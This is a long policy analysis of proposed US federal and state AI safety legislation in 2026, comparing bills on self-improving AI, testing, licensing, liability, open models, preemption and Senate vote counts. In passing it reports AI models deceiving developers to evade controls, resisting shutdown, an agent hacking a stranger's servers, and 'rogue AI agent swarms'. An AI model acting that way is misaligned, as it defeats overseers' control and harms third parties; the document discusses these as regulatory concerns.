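A House draft called the SAFE AI Act sets limits without defining self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit companies' "rate of growth in capabilities" or what they put into development, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim points out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

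Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines the AI it would ban by what the finished system can do, rather than how a company builds it. The bill would ban any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that a developer could easily modify to do so. It would also ban AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

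Here is an example to test these definitions. An agent at an AI company runs 300 small experiments overnight. It picks the most promising change to the training method and writes the code for the next model. In the morning an engineer reads a one-page summary and approves the training run.

| What the law would restrict | The overnight experiments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI doing more than a set share of research | Count toward the limit | The right share changes within months |
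| Research without human review | Probably allowed, since an engineer approved the result | A quick glance could count as review |
| Self-improvement that could escape human control | Allowed unless the new model could resist shutdown | Nobody may know until the model exists |
| Progress or inputs above a set limit | Allowed below the limit | Needs a reliable measure of ability |
| AI with human-level ability across many tasks | Illegal if they are meant to produce such a model | Today's best models may already qualify |

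The control test describes the danger best, but it would often come too late. A company might not find out that a model could resist shutdown until after building it, which is what the law was supposed to prevent.

The human-level test has the opposite problem, because current models already write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions at least as well as most people. A court could therefore decide that companies are breaking the law today. Sanders might accept that, but many senators who want to ban something more dangerous than current chatbots would not. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

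The SAFE approach looks the most workable because CAISI could change the limits as the technology changes. But it leaves the hardest decision to an office inside the Commerce Department. Under the quoted wording, companies would "specify" the bounds, so much would depend on whether CAISI could reject a bound that was too loose. In the meantime, the Whitesides bill would at least give CAISI better figures.

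California may have to define self-improving AI before Congress does. On December 7, a California state senator introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### Five bills, from reporting to prison

Democrats also disagree about how far the government should be allowed to interfere with a model before anything has gone wrong. The table compares five bills, with the mildest at the top. The description of who the FRONTIER Act covers comes from its July version. Sponsors would have to reintroduce all five bills in January.

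| Bill | Covered developers | Trigger | Regulator | Penalty or power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Companies that spend heavily on AI development | Outside assessment; serious incidents | New Commerce Department regulator | Block dangerous models | July version in House committees; revision released |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a system | Deployment | Energy Department | Fine of at least $1 million a day | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; no vote |
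| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced AI models | Release | New Commerce Department regulator | Refuse approval | Introduced in the Senate on December 3, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier AI companies | Internal use or release | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Civil penalties; emergency orders | House discussion draft |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Any person or company | Superintelligence; advanced development during the pause | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; closure of the company | Introduced in September 2026 |

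Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It had three sponsors from each party, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would collect incident reports and license private organizations to verify companies' safety work. The under secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

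That summary defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it happens "outside a designed evaluation" and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The exception for evaluations makes sense because researchers design tests to elicit deception, and Congress shouldn't punish them for finding it. But a company could catch a model lying in a test and have no duty under this definition to tell anyone.

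Under the spending test in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), development spending includes money for security and evaluation, so a company just below the threshold could bring itself under the law by doing more safety testing. Congress could easily fix this by excluding those costs. The general idea is sound because the test spares startups and is easier to check than a model's abilities.

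Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte has not signed on to it. The best argument for this light approach is that nobody yet knows what the right standards are, so the government should collect information first. ARI and its allies would reply that voluntary transparency has already failed, because companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

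Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require more of developers, who would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over information about their systems before deploying them. The bill would fine developers that refused to cooperate, but one that cooperated and got a bad result could still release its model unless Congress acted on the program's findings. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the two senators wrote in the letter Solender obtained. Of the three Senate bills in the table, only theirs has a Republican sponsor.

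### Approval before release

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would go further. His MONITOR Act, which he announced in a December 3 news release carried by Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system for advanced models. A company would need approval before releasing one, somewhat as a manufacturer does for an airliner.

In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. SAFE, a bill from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, comes closest to that description. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. MONITOR instead relies on independent verification organizations, as FRONTIER does.

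The senators divide differently over who should do the testing than over approval. Private testers can pay more than the government and can grow quickly if demand rises. Hickenlooper has spent two years on a bill to improve their methods, so he would probably be more comfortable with them. Stan reports that Klobuchar has said any deal must make developers work with government experts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* makes a good practical point in her favor, which is that with only about five frontier companies to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

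The institute was criticizing a proposal from OpenAI that would require a CAISI test before release but give CAISI no power to block the model. If CAISI missed a deadline, the company could release its model anyway, and a short-staffed CAISI would miss many deadlines. MONITOR and SAFE avoid this weakness by letting the regulator block a release, but a regulator with that power and too few staff will cause long delays, and companies will blame the law.

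SAFE meets all of the coalition's demands and is the only one of the three newest bills with a Republican sponsor. Its biggest fault is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in June 2027, the delayed measures would start in December 2028, about a month before the 120th Congress ends. At the recent pace of AI research, the companies might by then have automated most of the work that SAFE is supposed to limit.

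### A pause

Sanders and Casar's bill addresses the problem of delay by pausing development of the most advanced AI systems until a new department has written safety rules. Those systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. The pause would give companies a strong reason to help set up the department quickly, whereas under SAFE they could continue as usual for 18 months.

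It would also let opponents prolong the pause. A president who neglected to staff the department, or a Senate that refused to confirm its head, could keep the pause in place for years without anyone voting to extend it.

In *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, an interview with Popli (2026) published on December 7, Slotkin joined the senators calling for a pause. She wants an immediate stop to developing the most advanced models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China. She also called for a bipartisan joint committee modeled on the one for atomic energy, which gives Van Hollen's idea new support after his defeat.

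Slotkin's three pauses are more consistent than they might seem, because cutting off chips would slow China, though not stop it, while American companies waited. But her plan is hard to reconcile with Hickenlooper's position, since he wants American companies to move as fast as they can, and with the permitting law that he and 14 other Democrats had just voted for.

A Senate bill needs a House counterpart. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would be the easiest pair to combine, since both use private verifiers and a Commerce Department regulator. Negotiators would mostly have to settle whether a company needs permission for every release or the government steps in only when a model looks dangerous. SAFE does not appear to have a Senate version yet, and Schiff would be an obvious person to ask to sponsor one.

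### Liability

The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a company's AI agent, while doing a routine job for a customer, breaks into a stranger's servers and destroys records. Under ordinary negligence law, the stranger would have to prove the developer was careless, which could take years and a lot of expert testimony. A stricter rule could let the stranger recover the loss without that proof.

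Supporters of liability have a strong argument because the developer knows the most about its model. A developer that has to pay for every accident will look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and will keep looking after it passes the official test.

The best argument against it is that developers don't control how people use their products. The customer in the example might have given the agent passwords it shouldn't have had. Companies that fear lawsuits could also withhold useful products, particularly in medicine. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers publish information about how the AI works.

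Supporters can reply that a law could divide the cost between the developer and a careless customer, as courts already do in many accident cases. That answers most of the objection, but supporters have a harder time defending liability as a remedy for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, and the damage from a very bad pandemic would far exceed any AI developer's assets. Liability is therefore useful alongside testing but can't adequately replace it.

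Senators will also have to decide whether passing a mandatory evaluation should protect a company from lawsuits. Companies would accept the evaluations more readily if it did. But the 737 MAX had federal approval, and few people would say the approval should have stopped the victims' families from suing Boeing.

### Open models

Hickenlooper wants Congress to examine how to "promote competition and open-source innovation". Cantwell wants separate standards for open models, which would reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse and give their developers clear guidance.

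Defenders of open models, whose weights anyone can download, say these models stop a few companies from controlling the technology. Outside researchers can study them closely, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. The best open models are already Chinese. If Congress made it too risky for Americans to publish weights, American startups would probably use Chinese models instead, and the world would be no safer.

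Critics answer that no one can recall a dangerous model once it is published, and that users can remove its safeguards. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* describes a House proposal that would require the largest AI developers to be able to shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control. A developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so a strict version of the requirement would effectively ban the largest open models, even if Congress didn't intend to.

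A reasonable compromise would let developers publish most models freely and require approval only for those above some level of danger. Cantwell's separate standards could lead to such a rule. But people keep improving open models after release, so a model just below the threshold in March could be above it by June, and regulators would need to leave a generous margin. American limits also would not apply to a Chinese company, and critics have more trouble answering this point than any other part of the defenders' case.

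### Preemption

Democrats disagree with Republicans more than with each other about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, but they have changed their position during 2026. Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept a preemption bill before he persuaded Trahan, according to the legal research group LawAI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her.

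Their June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use them. It would have "federalized" safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The September Senate talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar also covered overriding state laws. But none of the three newest bills would preempt stronger state laws. Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy was pleased that it left room for Utah to write its own safeguards.

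Cruz has long warned of what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* noted. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, promised developers a "single, clear national standard". The patchwork argument is fairly weak for large companies, which can afford to follow several similar laws. A better argument is that a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state can make the decision for all 50. If California passed its moratorium, it could stop work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both headquartered there, even if Congress had voted against a ban.

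The reply is that Congress has had years to set rules for frontier models and hasn't. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI policy nationally and abroad. Overriding SB 53 with a weaker federal law would leave the public less protected than it is now.

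If Congress combined preemption with SAFE's 18-month delay, there could be no state or federal rules during those 18 months. Congress could avoid this gap by letting state laws stand until the equivalent federal rules took effect, and by overriding only state laws that cover the same duties. This compromise would not satisfy senators who want states to be able to go further than Congress.

### What hearings could settle

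A committee could learn a lot about self-improvement by asking the companies how they produced their figures. Senators could find out how many automated experiments an engineer actually reads, and whether anyone has ever refused to approve one. If engineers almost never refuse, both sides should be able to accept that a definition based on human review is worthless.

The argument over private and government testers is also mostly about facts. A committee could ask CAISI and two private firms to test the same model and compare their findings, speed and cost. Researchers could show senators how quickly they can remove the safeguards from an open model. Insurers could say how much coverage they would sell an AI developer and at what price, so the committee would know the largest accident that liability could realistically pay for.

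Hearings would do less to settle the argument over a pause. Evidence that the danger is higher or lower than people think could change some votes, but Hickenlooper and Slotkin could agree on the odds of a catastrophe and still disagree about how much of the American lead and how many new medicines to give up to reduce those odds. Hearings couldn't settle the core of the preemption dispute either. Witnesses can tell senators what it costs to comply with three state laws, but not whether Californians should be able to stop a technology that people in Texas want.

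## Whether a Democratic Senate could turn AI rules into law

Democrats can't pass an AI safety law on their own in 2027, whichever committee writes it. They need Republican votes to end a filibuster and many more to override a veto. A well-designed committee might help win a few of those votes, and it could investigate AI companies even if no bill passed.

### The vote count

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
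|---|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

The House count stood at 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans after Democrats won a Minnesota race by 317 votes (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). If Democrats win both, they will need 28 House Republicans instead of 30 to override a veto.

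The override figures assume that every senator votes. An absence has the same effect as a no vote when the Senate is trying to end a filibuster, but not when it is trying to override a veto. If six Republican senators missed an override vote, 63 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need seven Republicans. A Republican who disliked a veto but feared Trump could therefore help the override slightly by not voting.

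This also assumes that the 56 vote together, which is optimistic. King's *John Fetterman doesn't matter anymore* (2026) reports that in May the Pennsylvania senator was the only Democrat to oppose advancing a resolution to halt strikes on Iran, and that it failed 49 to 50. More than one Democrat could break away on AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that wanted to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping rules. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republican votes needed by one.

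A bill's popularity before a veto is also a poor guide to whether Congress will override the veto. In December 2025 a bill to help finish a water pipeline in Colorado, Hickenlooper's state, passed both chambers without objection. Trump vetoed it, and the House voted 248 to 177 to override him, 36 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. About 35 Republicans voted to override, and the same number would be enough in 2027 because Democrats will hold many more seats. But most House Republicans backed the veto of a bill they had just let pass, and fewer than 35 would probably vote to override a veto of a licensing system that OpenAI's investors hate.

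### Republicans who might vote yes

Seven Republican senators have backed AI safety measures or joined talks about them, but most of what they backed would not bind a company.

| Senator | Measure or talks | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Federal testing program, with daily fines | Yes |
| Jerry Moran, Kansas | Licenses for the most advanced models (2024) | Yes |
| John Thune, South Dakota | Guardrails on frontier models, in general terms | Unclear |
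| Ted Cruz, Texas | Talks on biological and nuclear risks | Unclear |
| Todd Young, Indiana | Standards from a federal AI office | No |
| Mike Rounds, South Dakota | The 2024 roadmap | No |
| Shelley Moore Capito, West Virginia | Guidelines for outside evaluation | No |

Only Hawley and Moran have sponsored binding rules, so Democrats start two votes short of the four they need and nine short of the 11. Thune and Cruz matter most among the others because their support would make other Republicans feel free to vote yes. In return, the two would probably want a federal law that overrides state ones. Thune, Young and Moran also face reelection in 2028, and none of them will want Trump to endorse a primary opponent.

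A bill on chip exports looks more promising than one on model testing. In their tracker of planned investigations, Hendrix and Jackson record reactions from several Republican senators to Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang and to the Commerce Department's handling of export controls. John Curtis of Utah demanded to know who in the government had weighed in and what they had told the board. The tracker also includes Tom Cotton, Kevin Cramer, Pete Ricketts and John Kennedy. Questioning one company is easier than voting for a law the president opposes, but an export bill would at least start with several Republicans who are already unhappy about the issue.

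Far fewer than 28 House Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills with Democrats. They include Jay Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, Celeste Maloy and Pat Harrigan. Mike Johnson of Louisiana, the outgoing speaker, by contrast, said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules, according to Solender.

### The White House's case against binding rules

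Trump has objected more bluntly than Johnson. On September 14 he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and wrote that China's president had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI. He expects AI and data centers to be the greatest engine of economic growth in history.

A more careful version of this argument is that Congress writes laws slowly and rarely revises them, while companies replace their models within months. A rule that fits the models of 2027 could be useless or harmful by 2029, whereas a voluntary agreement can change in a few weeks. Chinese developers also would not have to follow such a rule.

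The administration objects even more strongly to differing state laws. In an executive order in December 2025, Trump argued that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for startups. He told the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. So Trump wants Congress to pass an AI law, but not the one most Democrats have in mind. Democrats could offer to support overriding state laws in exchange for federal rules they want, although many of them would consider that too large a concession.

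### The September accord

The administration's alternative to legislation is an accord Trump signed on September 29 with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the commitments include independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining access they shouldn't have. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee safety.

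Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was a fair description in September, when the accord included no dates.

Five days later Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The task force is also meant to prevent overregulation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

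On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Standards for the companies' internal controls and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

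Democrats shouldn't dismiss the accord. If the companies comply, six of the most important AI developers will have outside auditors about three months after signing it. Hickenlooper's bill on outside evaluation would have taken more than two years just to produce advice on who is qualified to be an auditor.

However, the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so at first the auditors will have little to check against. Each company also picks and pays its own auditor. Public companies do the same for their financial audits, but their auditors answer to a regulator that can fine them or ban them from the business. The accord's auditors would have no comparable regulator.

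The accord may still be the easiest starting point for a law. Its signers did not rule out later legislation, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Democrats could introduce a bill that made the audits compulsory, fined companies that skipped them and required auditors to be financially independent. If the six companies opposed it, they would have to explain why they objected to a duty they had already accepted, and a veto would require Trump to explain why he was rejecting his own policy. Sanders and Slotkin would find the bill far too weak, but it would be stronger than anything Congress has passed on frontier models, and four Republicans might vote for it.

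### Attaching AI rules to a bill that has to pass

Democrats could also put AI rules inside a larger bill that Trump doesn't want to lose. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, pointed to this route in a Reuters article that AsiaOne carried.

The annual defense bill is the best candidate for carrying AI rules into law, and it has become law over a Trump veto before. In December 2020 Trump vetoed it, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode the veto within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. It was the only veto Congress overrode in his first term.

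Those lawmakers were voting for military pay and weapons, so the override doesn't show that they would have defended an AI rule. Party leaders and the heads of the Armed Services committees settle the defense bill's final text in private, and they usually drop whatever threatens the rest of the bill. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill with a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it, and the negotiators took it out in December. Republicans who wanted to preempt state AI laws also failed to get their measure into that bill.

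A rule about the Pentagon's purchases would have a better chance of surviving. Congress could, for example, forbid the Pentagon to buy a frontier model that had not passed an outside test. But a company could avoid the test by giving up defense contracts.

Spending bills give Democrats a different kind of leverage, because many government offices have to close if the bills don't pass. Congress can use a spending bill to bar an agency from spending money on something, such as approving certain chip exports. These restrictions normally last a year and would be an awkward way to build a regulator. If a fight over AI led to a shutdown, the federal staff who test models could be sent home.

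### Reconciliation and the filibuster rule

Budget reconciliation, which Democrats used for the Inflation Reduction Act, would be of limited use for passing AI rules. Any senator can challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. Democrats could use reconciliation to increase funding for the federal office that tests AI models, but not to pass a testing requirement on its own if a senator challenged it.

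Drafters can stretch the limits of reconciliation by tying policy to taxes or spending. In 2025 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. They tied the ban to federal broadband money, and the parliamentarian allowed a version of it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Democrats could similarly tax very large training runs and return the money to companies that pass an audit. Reconciliation would protect the bill from a filibuster, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

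Changing the filibuster rule would not get an AI bill past Trump's veto either. Democrats would need 51 votes to change it, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie against them, so they could lose five of their own. Schumer tried to change the rule for voting rights bills in January 2022 and lost 52 to 48 when two Democrats sided with the Republicans. If Democrats succeeded in 2027, they would no longer need four Republican votes to pass an AI bill, but they would still be 11 votes short of overriding a veto. The change might be worth making if the aim were to force Trump to veto a popular bill before the 2028 election, but the moderates from Kansas and Mississippi would be taking a big risk to give their party a campaign issue.

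### What the companies want

AI companies used to lobby mostly against binding rules, and a law now seems possible partly because some of them have changed their positions. In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay outlining legislation for the leading developers. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

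According to Axios' December report *AI leaders beg*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Supporting a slowdown in general is easier than supporting a particular bill. OpenAI's proposal would not let the government block a model, which suggests that the companies will disagree about the details.

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that large companies can afford inspectors and lawyers but smaller rivals can't, so the rules end up protecting the companies they were meant to restrain. This happens often enough in other industries that Amodei's critics don't need to prove bad faith.

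Some critics on the left are suspicious for another reason. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so quickly. Wimbish and Dayen would rather the government use the laws it already has.

The capture argument fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Expensive assessments could well hurt small companies if the law covered those companies, which is why the bills in Congress apply only above spending or computing thresholds. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-protection, since it would first slow whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up. The money argument explains it better, because if every company has to wait, each can save money on its next training run without losing its place. The rule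 could be a good one even if either motive is real. Senators should judge the proposal by what it would require of Anthropic, and they might ask Amodei under oath what Anthropic would do if Congress never acted.

### Polls and the chance of a crisis

A Reuters poll published in October 2026 found that most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and that most wanted new regulations. AsiaOne's article on the poll gives no percentages, sample size or question wording, so it is hard to say how strong those views are.

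In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including 79 percent of Republicans, and 9 percent chose speed. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21 percent said too far.

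Gallup's wording favors regulation. It mentions slower development but not China, higher prices or lost jobs, which opponents of a bill would bring up often. People can also support a rule without caring much about it, which is a better reason for doubt. Schumer seems to think voters care most about their household bills. AsiaOne reports that two days after the election, he named protection from data centers' energy costs as one of his priorities.

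A crisis could make voters care more, and Mills thinks it could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. He told Reuters that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". Investors apparently saw some risk of legislation too, since technology shares fell sharply on November 5, though they were also worried about whether AI spending would pay off.

Solender makes a similar point about crises, with three examples. After the pandemic and the January 6 attack, Congress passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion chip and research law and the first major gun safety law in decades, all with votes from both parties. These laws are good evidence that a crisis can produce 60 votes in the Senate, but not that it can overcome a veto, because President Joe Biden wanted all three.

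The law requiring the Justice Department to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein is a better comparison. Trump opposed the bill for months, then dropped his opposition in November 2025 when he could see that he was going to lose. The House passed it 427 to 1, the Senate agreed without a recorded vote, and he signed it. Democrats might not need an override vote on AI if 11 Republican senators made it clear in advance that they would vote to override a veto.

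The crisis would have to be worse than anything so far. In September, a week after Anthropic and OpenAI employees issued public warnings, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and systems. Congress went home for the election without voting on the senators' bill.

### Investigations without a new law

Democrats will gain some powers on January 3 that Trump can't veto. AsiaOne reports that in October Zoe Lofgren of California and other leading Democrats on House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and list the times their AI tools had done things their designers did not intend. Democrats were in the minority, so the companies could have ignored the letters. In January the committees can subpoena the same information. Casar already wants AI executives to testify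 under oath.

Nominations are a second source of pressure. Republicans will need six Democrats and Vance's tie-breaking vote to confirm anyone who runs export controls or the federal AI office. Individual senators can also place holds, which are threats to object when the leader tries to confirm someone quickly. As the majority, Democrats can decline to schedule a vote. They could demand that a nominee promise to publish the results of model tests, though that promise wouldn't have the force of law. Trump could respond by appointing an acting official, who can usually serve for 210 days and sometimes much longer.

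Hendrix and Jackson sort the planned investigations into ten categories. One covers AI companies and policy. Others cover chips, data centers, surveillance, Elon Musk's companies and the White House's ties to industry, and most of these clearly fall under an existing committee. The entries for November 22 and 23 are all about Nvidia and chips. Even Gallego, who had asked in September for a bipartisan committee on AI's long-term dangers, called on Congress on November 23 to find out who had traded Nvidia's stock before the announcement.

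That is the best argument in the tracker for a select committee. Senators investigated chips because there was a scandal about them. The committees will have plenty of other scandals to choose from, because Democrats also plan to look into how Trump and his family have become richer since he returned to office, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Staff who work only on AI would keep reading safety tests while others investigated Trump's finances.

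Senators could start with the accord by asking the six companies which auditors they had hired by December 31, how much they were paying them and what the auditors had found. Thorough audits would give senators less reason to rush a law. But if one company had hired a friendly firm to write a ten-page report, a hearing about it might do more to win over four Republicans than another year of warnings.

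The Commerce Committee could do the same job if Cantwell made it a priority. The House could also create a select committee before the Senate does. Solender reports that Rep. Ted Lieu of California privately pitched Democratic leaders on a bipartisan one for AI. The House has no filibuster, so its 260 Democrats could create the committee by themselves in the first week of January, while Hickenlooper was still seeking the fourth Republican he needs.
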